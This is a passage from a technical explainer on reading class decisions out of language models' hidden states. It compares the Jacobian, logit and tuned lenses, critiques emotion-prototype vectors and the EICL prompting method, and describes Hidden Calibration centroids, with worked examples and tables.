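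A smaller test on an open model had similar results. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applied two of the lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first at layers 22–24 and later showed words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29.

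The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens can also be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that the Italian model Minerva-7B seemed to represent but left out of its answers. In layers 61% to 94% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens found such words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The gap was two to four prompts in every range of layers. Gurnee and colleagues also describe the logit lens as very useful in practice, despite its noise in earlier layers.

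### How readouts change with depth

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, where its top tokens almost never matched the model's next token and its scores looked close to random. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, the readouts contained recognizable concepts, which often stayed near the top across neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readouts shifted to the model's next token, and the three lenses became almost identical, so the choice between them matters little there.

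The early layers may be noisy because the model hasn't yet formed concepts it could put into words, or because it has formed them in a way the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open. Yan and colleagues give some support to the second explanation with their finding that the error from replacing the remaining layers with a single matrix is largest in early layers, where the most computation remains. *U-Space* (2026) also describes a later variant, the R-Lens, that reads earlier layers more cleanly by limiting how errors build up when computing the Jacobian.

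The tuned lens can be misleading at these depths because it still gives plausible tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b. The constant doesn't depend on the text, so it can improve the average prediction without containing any information about the query. Subtracting b·u_i from each label's score would remove the constant's contribution.

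### Nanda's review

Anthropic asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens and describes an attempt to repeat the results on Qwen 3.6 27B. He and two colleagues computed the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which was reasonable because Gurnee and colleagues had found that the Jacobian lens outperformed the other two lenses with as few as 10.

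Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results on the six kinds of prompt were mixed. The multilingual and misspelling tests worked. The association scores looked poor, but he counts the test as a success because relevant words ranked high and his dataset accepted only one answer per prompt. The multi-step recall results were ambiguous, which he blames on questions that were too easy. Poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. The layers also divided into bands, but less cleanly than in Sonnet 4.5.

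The review also suggests why the tuned lens skips intermediate steps. Nanda treats it as a form of regression that learns what the final hidden state tends to contain when a given concept is present earlier, including anything later layers typically compute from that concept. A Jacobian measures the effect of an extremely small increase in the concept, too small to trigger that further computation. He therefore thinks it better describes what h already contains.

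For example, suppose that one entry x of h is 2 when a text is about a spider and 0 otherwise, and that a later layer adds 4 to the logit of "eight" whenever x is above 1. In a regression across texts, the logit rises by 2 per unit of x, so "eight" gets a score of 4 when x is 2. But a tiny change in x from 0 or 2 doesn't cross the threshold, so the derivative is 0 at both values and the Jacobian lens gives "eight" a score of 0. This is arguably right, because the later layer hasn't computed "eight" yet.

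Yan and colleagues show that this contrast doesn't always hold. If hidden states follow a normal distribution and the remaining layers act as a smooth function, the average Jacobian equals the slope of a least-squares regression. In the example, a normally distributed x would sometimes fall near the threshold, where the logit changes steeply. This would raise the average derivative to the regression slope, so the Jacobian lens would also pick up "eight".

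The two lenses still differ despite this result. The proof treats the final hidden state as a function of a single earlier one, but in a real model the final state also depends on hidden states at other positions. A Jacobian holds those fixed, while a regression can pick up their correlation with h. The tuned lens also predicts only the next token, whereas the Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens. Nanda notes that in the paper's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Much of the measured advantage may therefore come from including later positions rather than from using derivatives.

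Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to produce many false positives, either because the method makes errors or because people misread its output. He recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses about what a model is doing and considers it less useful for confirming them. He also notes that there is still a lack of data on its reliability and false positive rate.

### What a leading label can mean

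If "sad" has the highest score among the labels at a middle layer, the model may be about to answer "sad". Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" had a high lens score in a late layer, and the model answered "Soccer". They repeated this with fourteen categories and ten candidate answers in each. The candidates' ranking by lens score was usually close to their ranking by next-token logit, and closer at later layers.

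The leading label may also be an intermediate result. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. If these three numbers were the classes, a readout would select a different class at each of those depths, and only the last would match the model's output.

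In some tasks, the intermediate step isn't one of the labels. Another prompt told the model that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to choose between A and B. At the end of the prompt, the middle layers favoured words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. A readout restricted to "A" and "B" would miss the words that best describe the decision at that point.

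A concept can also score highly without appearing in the output. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the readout across a range of layers. In the final layers, the readout changed to "edly", the next piece of "crookedly". Telling the model to ignore a concept produced a weaker readout than telling it to concentrate on the concept, but a stronger one than giving no instruction. Sometimes, just mentioning the concept raised its score almost as much as asking the model to think about it.

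This matters for classification because prompts often list the permitted labels. "Sad" could score highly partly because the word appears in the instructions. This effect doesn't always dominate, however. The prompt about repeating or switching included both strategies, but only the one that fitted the situation scored highly. A correction like contextual calibration would help show how much the text being classified contributes to the score.

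A low label score can also mislead, because a model can use a category without the category's name appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly gave "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top tokens as it read the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. A label's score may therefore be low only because the task doesn't require the model to name the category.

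Labels with more than one token are still a problem at earlier layers because all three lenses work mainly with single tokens, as Barez and colleagues note.

The choice of layer can also make a readout look better than it is. With dozens of layers to try, one may match the model's answers on a small test set by chance. *U-Space* avoids this by fixing the layer in advance, two-thirds of the way through each model. Another option is to choose the layer using one set of queries and measure agreement on another.

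Even at a well-chosen layer, the label scores may match the correct answer better than they match the model's own answer. Belrose and colleagues found that when the demonstrations had wrong labels, middle-layer scores could be more accurate than the final output. The lens score alone isn't enough to tell whether it matches the model's answer or the correct one.

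## Emotion prototypes and the emotion a model names

Each lens builds its class representations from the unembedding vectors of the label tokens. Ren and colleagues instead built representations of emotions by prompting the model about each emotion and recording how its hidden states changed. They concluded that a model compares the hidden state of a text with an internal vector for each emotion, and that the more similar the two are, the more likely the model is to name that emotion. They call these vectors prototypes, after a theory of how people sort things into categories.

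Prototype theory grew out of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s. According to the theory, people judge an item by its similarity to a typical case, so some members fit a category better than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. On the older, classical view, a category has a definition, which a thing either meets or doesn't. In exemplar theory, a rival to prototype theory, people compare an item with many remembered members instead of a single summary.

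An earlier preprint from the same group, *E-ICL* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used the word "prototype" for the demonstrations in the prompt. In its pilot experiments, ChatGPT and Claude classified emotions more accurately when the query was more similar to the demonstrations. These experiments measured accuracy and did not use either model's hidden states. The 2025 study instead uses "prototype" for representations inside the model, and makes a claim about which emotion the model names, whether or not it is correct.

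### Extracting a vector for each emotion

The method starts with dialogues that express the target emotion, such as sadness. The model receives each dialogue twice, once with a positive prompt and once with a negative prompt. The positive prompt tells it to infer the dialogue from the perspective of the emotion "sad" and to reply with "Emotion:" followed by the emotion it infers. The negative prompt is the same but replaces "sad" with an emotion drawn at random from the dataset's full list.

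For each dialogue and each layer, Ren and colleagues subtract the hidden state under the negative prompt from the one under the positive prompt:

d = h⁺ − h⁻.

Both prompts contain the same dialogue, so the subtraction should remove the dialogue's topic and grammar and leave the effect of changing the named emotion. At each layer, the researchers then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences from all the dialogues. PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component, which becomes the emotion's class representation at that layer.

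As a check, they averaged each emotion's vectors over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the averages by cosine similarity. Similar emotions had more similar vectors.

To score a query, they take its hidden states at the colon in "Emotion:", just before the model's answer. The class score is the dot product averaged over all L layers:

score = (h_1·c_1 + h_2·c_2 + … + h_L·c_L) / L,

where h_1 is the hidden state after the first layer and c_1 is the emotion's vector for that layer.

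### The similarity test

Ren and colleagues computed these similarity scores for Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B on three emotion datasets: EDOS, Empathetic Dialogues and GoEmotions. They ranked the emotions from highest to lowest score and plotted the probability that the model predicted each one. The probability fell with the score. They infer that similarity matching drives the model's decision, as prototype theory would suggest.

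The study plots this result as curves and gives no values in the text. It also doesn't report top-1 agreement, the share of queries where the highest-scoring emotion was the one the model named. It doesn't specify whether "probability" means a share of queries or the average softmax probability. If it means a share of queries and the researchers sorted the emotions separately for each query, the first point on each curve would be the top-1 agreement.

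The same curves could have several other explanations. The objections below come from reasoning about the published method, not from experiments testing the study's claim.

### Falling curves can hide frequent misses

A curve can fall at every rank even if the ranking is wrong for most queries. The invented results below are for 100 queries and six emotions.

| Rank of the emotion the model named | Queries, ranking 1 | Queries, ranking 2 |
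|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 3 | 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 |

Both curves fall at every step, but the top emotion matches the model's answer 90% of the time under ranking 1 and 30% of the time under ranking 2. Ranking 2 still contains some information, since a random ranking would put the model's answer first on about 17 queries. But it would poorly explain why the model called a particular text "sad". Reporting top-1 agreement next to the chance level would show which case applies.

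The curve could also fall even if the scores didn't depend on the individual texts. Suppose a model answers "neutral" on half of all queries and the vector for "neutral" always has the highest score. The first point on the curve would then be 50%, even though the ranking never changes. This could happen with GoEmotions, where 1,606 of the 3,442 texts in the study's classification experiments are labeled "neutral". One control would be to rank the emotions for each query using the hidden states of another, randomly chosen query. If the curve fell just as steeply, it would reflect the model's general preference for certain labels.

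Another control is to measure agreement separately on the queries the model gets wrong. There should be plenty of them, since Phi-3.5-mini was right on only 40% of the EDOS queries with ordinary demonstrations.

### Vectors that may encode the label word

The positive prompt for sadness contains the word "sad", while the negative prompt nearly always contains a different emotion word. The difference between their hidden states may therefore encode the word in the instruction more than the emotion in the dialogue. The model may even repeat that word as its answer.

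At the last layer, repetition alone could produce a vector that predicts the model's answers. Suppose the model answers "sad" after the positive prompt and "angry" after the negative one. With no bias, and with the normalization weights folded into the unembedding vectors, this means

h⁺·(u_sad − u_angry) > 0,

h⁻·(u_sad − u_angry) < 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(h⁺ − h⁻)·(u_sad − u_angry) > 0.

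The difference vector thus favours "sad" over "angry" in the same way as the output layer. If the principal component captures what such differences have in common, its dot product with a new query's final hidden state may mostly duplicate the logit of "sad". The curve would then fall even in a model whose only emotion prototypes are its unembedding vectors.

The finding that similar emotions have similar vectors doesn't rule this out, because words for similar emotions also tend to have similar vectors. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found that much of the structure among emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B, including which emotions were neighbours, was already present in the token embeddings, before the model's layers had processed the text.

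One remedy is to build the vectors from texts that express an emotion without naming it. Hollowell used 205,200 short stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 171 emotions. In a hand-checked sample of 300, he found no story that used its own emotion word. For each emotion, he averaged the hidden states from the 50th token of each story onward and subtracted the average over all emotions. He then removed directions that accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. When a document contained a vector's emotion word, the vector responded most strongly to that word only 6.1% of the time, so the vectors did more than detect their own labels.

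The vectors could also depend on which model writes the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) addresses this by having two models each write a set of stories and then running both models on both sets.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides a stricter set of test texts. It pairs 192 short scenes, none of which names its emotion, with neutral versions that keep the same characters and setting. In one scene, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the brother has only co-signed the account. A class score for anger should be higher for the first scene, although neither contains a word for anger.

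These scenes extend a set of 96 from *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which covers three topics for each emotion. Grief, for example, can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. If a supposed grief vector responds only to the scenes about death, it may represent death rather than grief. Keeman reports that across six models, classifying texts into eight emotions from their hidden states was only 1–7% less accurate on the original set than on texts with emotion words. Hidden states therefore carry information about emotions even when the text doesn't name them, but this result doesn't show whether the vectors of Ren and colleagues capture that information.

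A story's vocabulary can still hint at an emotion when the emotion words are left out. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, on stories about 12 emotions written under instructions not to name the emotion. Directions built from the averaged word vectors of other stories picked the right emotion 41–51% of the time. Using only the static vector of each emotion's name gave 28–33%, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. A story about despair that never uses "desperate" is still likely to contain words that often appear near it, such as those for arrest or losing a job.

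A fair test of emotion prototypes would include two baselines, one using static vectors of the emotion names to score queries and the other using the logit lens. The prototypes should predict the model's answers better than either. Another useful control would change the labels, for example by telling the model to answer "A" for sad and "B" for angry. If the vector for sadness still predicted when the model answered "A", it would have to contain more than a tendency to output "sad".

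### Signs and averages in the principal component

PCA finds a line through a set of vectors but doesn't determine which way along the line is positive. If v is the first principal component, −v is an equally valid result. The choice matters for a class score because

h·(−v) = −(h·v).

If the sadness vector had the wrong sign, the hidden states that most resemble sadness would get the lowest scores for "sad". With 32 layers and 32 emotions, there are 1,024 signs to set, and Ren and colleagues don't describe a rule for setting them. *Representation Engineering* (2023), one of the sources for their approach, sets the sign using the labels of the prompts used to build the vector.

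Random signs would tend to flatten the curve, so the fall that Ren and colleagues observed suggests that most of the influential signs were right. Choosing the signs that best matched the test queries would be a worse problem, because it would build some of the agreement into the scores. Setting every sign on separate prompt pairs, so that the positive-minus-negative differences have a positive average score, avoids this.

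PCA usually also subtracts the average vector before it looks for the main direction. This could remove exactly what the method is meant to find. Suppose four dialogues give these differences for "sad":

(3, 2), (3, −2), (3, 1), (3, −1).

All four share a first entry of 3, which might be the effect of naming sadness. The second entry might depend on which emotion the negative prompt happened to name. The average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves

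(0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 1), (0, −1).

When the average is subtracted, the first principal component is (0, 1) or (0, −1). It reflects the random emotions in the negative prompts and misses the effect of naming sadness. Without subtracting the average, the main direction would be (1, 0) or (−1, 0), as intended. Ren and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) avoids both problems when extracting a direction from slow to fast reasoning. The researchers reversed the subtraction for half of about 4,000 pairs, so the shared direction would mostly cancel out of the average but still show up as variation. They flipped the component if the slow-to-fast differences had a negative average score, then tested it on another 2,000 pairs. A simpler alternative is the average difference itself, which has a definite sign and is (3, 0) in the example.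 Hollowell also built his emotion vectors from differences between averages.

### From similarity to decision

Averaging the dot products gives every layer equal weight only if the layers' vectors have similar lengths. Principal components normally have length 1, but hidden states can be much longer at some layers than at others. Suppose a model has three layers with hidden states of length 10, 20 and 100. At the first two layers, the cosine is 0.3 for "sad" and 0.1 for "afraid". At the last layer, it is 0.04 for "sad" and 0.12 for "afraid". The dot products are then 3, 6 and 4 for "sad" and 1, 2 and 12 for "afraid". "Afraid" has the higher average, 5 against 4.3, although "sad" has the higher dot product at two of the three layers.

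If the hidden states with the largest norms are in the last layers, the average will depend mainly on those layers, where label scores are already close to the final logits. A good match there would reveal little about how the model reached its decision. Separate curves for each layer would show whether the emotion vectors also predict the answer in the middle layers, where a match would be more informative.

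Even a match there wouldn't show that the model uses the similarity to choose its answer, because Ren and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states. They could test this by changing a hidden state's component along the vector for "sad" and measuring whether the model becomes more or less likely to name that emotion. Changes of the same size in random directions would serve as a control.

The connection with prototype theory is also weak. Whatever the task, a transformer's output layer compares the hidden state with one stored vector per label token. A falling curve at that point therefore wouldn't favour prototypes over a comparison with individual demonstrations earlier in the model. Researchers could separate the two accounts by checking whether an emotion's single vector predicts the answer better than the query's similarity to each demonstration does.

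### EICL and its gains in accuracy

Ren and colleagues use the similarity claim to motivate a prompting method called Emotion In-Context Learning (EICL). They argue that demonstrations on the same topic as the query can have the wrong emotion, which makes the query's hidden state less accurate. For a query about worrying over a meeting, a demonstration about looking forward to a meeting would be less useful than one about anxiety before some other event.

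EICL uses an auxiliary emotion classifier, a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained on a different emotion dataset. The classifier turns the query and each available example into a 768-dimensional vector, and EICL selects as demonstrations the five examples whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's.

EICL then gives each demonstration several emotion labels with weights. Suppose a demonstration's correct label is "excited", but the classifier also assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "joyful" and 0.3 to "hopeful". EICL multiplies these by 0.2, so "joyful" gets a weight of 0.10, "hopeful" gets 0.06 and "excited" gets the remaining 0.84. Finally, the prompt lists the emotions with the highest classifier probabilities for the query and instructs the language model to consider those first.

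The table shows selected results, including the four cases where EICL was less accurate than ordinary demonstrations. The classifier's own accuracy comes from the 2024 preprint by Ren and colleagues. The number of emotions varies because each experiment used only those that the dataset shared with the classifier.

| Dataset | Emotions | Language model | No demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | EICL | Classifier alone |
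|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDOS | 41 | Claude Haiku | 25.8% | 36.8% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| EDOS | 41 | Mistral-Nemo | 33.6% | 40.4% | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 32 | ChatGPT | 36.4% | 42.9% | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| GoEmotions | 19 | ChatGPT | 33.2% | 41.4% | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| GoEmotions | 19 | Mistral-Nemo | 28.2% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| EDOS | 19 | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 27.7% | 43.3% |
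| Empathetic Dialogues | 17 | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 41.6% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| EmpatheticIntent | 19 | Claude Haiku | 53.6% | 67.9% | 66.2% | 41.2% |

EICL was more accurate than ordinary demonstrations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results for Llama and Claude to these models' difficulty recognizing certain emotions. They attribute Mistral's lower accuracy on GoEmotions to the dataset's large share of neutral texts. Mistral's F1 score on that dataset, which gives every emotion equal weight, improved.

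The largest gains came on the version of EDOS with 41 emotions, where the classifier alone was 17 to 26 percentage points more accurate than each of the five language models without demonstrations. The 2025 study's comparison reverses the signs for Phi, Mistral and Llama, which makes the classifier look worse than those models. With EICL, Claude reached 54.2%, only 2.5 points above the classifier. Much of its improvement could therefore have come from following the classifier's suggestions.

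This can't be the whole explanation, because EICL also improved ChatGPT's accuracy on GoEmotions, where the classifier was right only a quarter of the time. The choice of demonstrations may have helped there. In the 2024 preprint, removing either the weighted labels or the list of likely emotions improved performance on that dataset.

In either case, the gains don't show whether the similarity claim is true. EICL adds information about the correct emotion to the prompt, which could help a model that matches prototypes, one that compares the query with individual demonstrations, or one that just follows the list. The list seems to influence the answer directly. Ren and colleagues found that when the classifier was much weaker than the language model (by about 15 points, for example), the model sometimes did better without the division into likely and unlikely emotions, because the classifier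 tended to rule out the right one.

A more direct test would compute the class scores for the same queries under ordinary demonstrations and under EICL. If similarity to the prototypes determines the answer, the model's answer should change on the same queries as the top-scoring emotion, including when the answer goes from right to wrong. Outside researchers could run this test on Phi, Mistral and Llama, but not on Claude or ChatGPT, whose hidden states they can't access.

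## Class averages that beat the model's own answers

Ren and colleagues built each emotion's vector from pairs of prompts. A more direct way to represent a class is to compute a centroid. Hakaze Cho and five colleagues do this in a method called Hidden Calibration, which they describe in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (posted in 2024 and published in 2025 at NAACL, a language processing conference). In their experiments, the nearest centroid usually predicted the correct answer much better than the model's own label scores did.

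### Hidden Calibration step by step

The method starts with a calibration set of labelled texts. Each text becomes the query of an ordinary prompt, with k demonstrations before it and the cue "Label:" after it. Cho and colleagues run the model on each prompt and record h, the vector at the last token that the model passes to its output layer. They then average the vectors of all queries with the same true label. If n queries belong to class A, its centroid is

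c_A = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n.

For a new query, they build a prompt of the same form, record its h and measure the Euclidean distance from h to each centroid. They predict the class with the nearest centroid. The model's weights don't change. The label words still appear in the demonstrations, but their unembedding vectors aren't used to make the prediction.

Distance is closely related to the dot product. Expanding the squared distance between h and a centroid c gives

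‖h − c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·c + ‖c‖²,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With the sign reversed, so that a higher number means a closer match, this becomes

−‖h − c‖² = 2h·c − ‖c‖² − ‖h‖².

The last term is the same for every class, so it can't affect the ranking. Dropping it and halving the rest leaves the class score

h·c − ‖c‖²/2.

The nearest centroid to a hidden state h is the centroid c with the largest value of h·c − ‖c‖²/2. This has the same form as a logit with a bias, h·u + b, where c replaces u and −‖c‖²/2 replaces b.

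In the first section's example, h = (2, 1), c_A = (1, 0.5) and c_B = (3, 0). The dot products are 2.5 for A and 6 for B. Subtracting the corrections of 0.625 for A and 4.5 for B leaves 1.875 and 1.5, so A has the higher score, which matches the result by Euclidean distance.

With two classes, the difference between their scores is

(h − m)·(c_A − c_B),

where m is the point halfway between the centroids. The boundary between the classes passes through m at right angles to the line that joins them. Cho and colleagues chose this simple rule on purpose. A more flexible classifier might owe its success to its own training, whereas a good result from plain averages suggests that the hidden states were already well sorted.

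### Ten datasets and six models

The experiments covered ten datasets, including news topics, restaurant and laptop reviews, poems, financial news, and hate speech and emotion in tweets. The six models ranged from GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, to a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2. None generates reasoning before answering. Each class had 16 calibration examples, and each test set had up to 512 texts. The researchers repeated every experiment five times.

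They report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A class's F1 score combines how often the method is right when it predicts that class with the share of the class's texts that it finds.

The table compares four methods by their average macro F1 over the ten datasets. Batch calibration, the best method for correcting label scores, subtracts each label's average probability over many queries. The Llama 3 results use four demonstrations instead of eight because the researchers left out one dataset when they tested that model with eight.

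| Model | Demonstrations | Label scores | Batch calibration | Centroids of output probabilities | Centroids of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 8 | 27.9 | 42.3 | 35.4 | 48.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 8 | 29.0 | 36.2 | 44.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 6.9B | 8 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 39.2 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 | 40.8 | 44.3 | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 34B | 8 | 41.5 | 47.3 | 52.5 | 69.2 |

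On average, hidden-state centroids beat the plain label scores by 19 to 28 points and batch calibration by 6 to 22. The gain over label scores varied widely between tasks and was largest where the label scores had done badly. With centroids instead of its own label scores, Llama 2 34B rose from 9.2 to 83.0 on news topics but fell from 88.7 to 84.8 on film reviews.

They also did well on a dataset with six types of question, raising Llama 2 13B's score from 23.2 to 75.6. But they gave little or no benefit on a hate-speech dataset in which one of the four classes made up 87% of the texts, and the same model's score fell from 24.0 to 20.1.

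The method needs few examples. In a test of OPT-2.7B on four datasets, centroids outperformed the other methods even with one calibration text per class, and they kept improving as the number of texts rose to 128. Label-based calibration didn't benefit from the extra texts. With one text per class, the average is a single hidden state, so the method finds the most similar example. The centroids have an advantage over the model because they use labelled texts that the model never sees in its prompt.

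### Centroids of output probabilities

The fifth column of the table shows a control experiment. Cho and colleagues repeated the procedure with the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary instead of the hidden state h. Centroids of these probabilities scored 8 to 17 points lower than centroids of hidden states.

The researchers' explanation is that the probabilities contain less information than h, because the model computes them from h and they can't contain anything about the text that h lacks. The second part is true, but it doesn't follow that much information is lost. The logarithms of the probabilities give every logit up to a shared constant. Since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and h has only a few thousand entries, it would usually be possible to recover h from the logits.

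A more likely reason is that the softmax distorts distances. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.01%, it becomes a hundred times as likely, but the distance between two lists of probabilities barely changes. That distance depends mostly on a few common tokens. If so, the control shows that the classes are easier to separate by distance in the hidden states than in the probabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying that information is lost.

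### A poor direction for dividing the classes

To see why label scores do badly, Cho and colleagues ran OPT-2.7B on 2,048 restaurant-review prompts, each with eight demonstrations, and plotted the final hidden states in two dimensions. Positive and negative reviews formed two clusters, but the clusters overlapped heavily along the direction u_positive − u_negative, the difference between the label tokens' unembedding vectors. A line halfway between the two centroids separated them much better.

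The invented example below shows how this can happen. Four reviews have two-dimensional hidden states. Only the second entry depends on sentiment, while the first might reflect something like the order of the demonstrations. The centroids are (0, 1) for positive and (0, −1) for negative, and u_positive − u_negative is (1, 0.5).

| Hidden state | Correct answer | Logit difference | Model's answer | Nearest centroid |
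|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | positive | 2.5 | positive | positive |
| (−2, 1) | positive | −1.5 | negative | positive |
| (2, −1) | negative | 1.5 | positive | negative |
| (−2, −1) | negative | −2.5 | negative | negative |

The model gets two reviews wrong because its label direction gives the first entry twice as much weight as the second. Moving the cut-off from zero to 2 corrects the model's answer for the third review, but no cut-off gets all four right. In Villuri and colleagues' YES-or-NO task, however, changing only the cut-off greatly improved accuracy.

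For the same reason, contextual calibration can't correct a bad direction. With two labels, it adds a constant to the logit difference, which shifts the boundary without rotating it. Rotating the boundary would require rescaling the logits, but the method rescales probabilities, so Cho and colleagues are wrong to describe it as rotating the boundary within narrow limits.

They also measured the overlap on the full vectors. For each pair of classes, they computed the difference between the two class probabilities for every query, plotted its distribution for each true class, and measured the area S under both curves. If the classes are equally common, any rule based on that difference gets at least S/2 of the queries wrong. An overlap of 0.6, for example, means at least 30% errors even with the best cut-off. The overlaps were consistently high for label scores, with or without calibration,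 and much lower for centroids.

Centroids are specific to a dataset, though. In another test with OPT-2.7B, Cho and colleagues built centroids for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" from one dataset and used them on a second dataset with the same labels. Between restaurant and laptop reviews, the transferred centroids still gained 21 and 29 points over the label scores, compared with 37 to 39 for each dataset's own centroids. For every other pair of datasets, the gain was below 10 points and sometimes slightly negative. A centroid for "positive" is therefore better understood as the average positive text in one dataset than as the model's general concept of positivity.

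### Accuracy and agreement

A readout that is right more often than the model must disagree with it on some queries. For example, if the readout is right on 86% of queries and the model on 70%, then the readout is right and the model wrong on at least 16% of queries.

The real disagreement can be much larger. On news topics, Llama 2 13B with eight demonstrations had a macro F1 of 9.17 in all five runs. A classifier gets exactly this score if it gives all 512 texts the same label and is right on 115, so the model almost certainly predicted one label throughout. The centroids scored 80.5 on the same task, which requires using all four labels. They could agree with the model only on the texts to which they assigned that one label, probably about a quarter of the total.

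The centroids' high accuracy therefore shows that h contains the class of the text, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information to answer. At the final layer, the model probably often doesn't, because it uses h only to compute label scores. When it chooses between labels A and B, any part of h at right angles to u_A − u_B has no effect on the choice, however well that part separates the classes. An earlier layer may still have used the same information while computing h.

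Cho and colleagues compare the centroids only with the true labels. The invented counts below, for 200 film reviews, show how to report the centroids' agreement with the model's answers as well.

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Reviews | Nearest centroid: positive | Nearest centroid: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 90 | 82 | 8 |
| positive | negative | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| negative | positive | 50 | 12 | 38 |
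| negative | negative | 50 | 3 | 47 |

The model is right on the 140 reviews in the first and last rows and wrong on the other 60. The next table shows how often the nearest centroid matches each kind of answer.

| Nearest centroid matches | All 200 reviews | Model right (140) | Model wrong (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct answer | 86% | 92% | 72% |
| the model's answer | 73% | 92% | 28% |

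The last column shows that the centroids usually give the correct answer when the model doesn't, so they would explain its mistakes poorly. With more than two classes, a readout can also match neither the model's answer nor the correct one, so the two shares in that column no longer add up to 100%.

A 73% match also sounds better than it is, since two classifiers sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

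κ = (P_observed − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the example, the model outputs "positive" on 70% of reviews and the centroids give "positive" on 51%. If their answers were unrelated, both would be "positive" on 35.7% of reviews and both "negative" on 14.7%, so they would agree on 50.4%. They actually agree on 73%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.46. Kappa between the centroids and the correct answers is 0.72.

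The same counts could test whether centroids grouped by the model's answers match its errors more often than those grouped by the true labels. This wouldn't work for the news topics above, where a model that always gives the same answer would leave only one centroid.

### Agreement with conventional classifiers

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, used kappa to compare language models with conventional classifiers. For each query, they used a separate model, Sentence-BERT, to pick the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar labelled texts. The language model received these texts as demonstrations, and the classifiers learned only from them.

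One classifier used k-nearest-neighbours, in which the most similar examples vote on the label. Since it had only the demonstrations to choose from, it returned the most common label among them. A version that gave more weight to more similar examples produced nearly the same results. The other classifier was logistic regression, which learned a weight for each word in the demonstrations. Neither classifier used the language model's hidden states.

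The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations. Narnoli and Surdeanu report the share of identical answers separately for queries whose demonstrations all had the same label and for all other queries. The table shows the weighted average of these two rates.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, nearest neighbours | Accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | Identical answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
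| AG News | four news topics | 88% | 89% | 91% | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | positive or negative | 72% | 92% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Implicit Prompts | offensive or not | 78% | 78% | 93% | 0.33 |
| SemEval-2019 | sentiment of tweets | 46% | 70% | 49% | 0.30 |
| AuTexTification | human or machine text | 59% | 58% | 56% | 0.09 |

On AuTexTification, the two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but they agree little more often than they would by chance. On Implicit Prompts, they give the same answer 93% of the time, but kappa is only 0.33 because both label nearly every text offensive and would agree on about 89% of texts by chance. Accuracy alone in the first case, or raw agreement alone in the second, would make it look as if the classifiers behaved alike.

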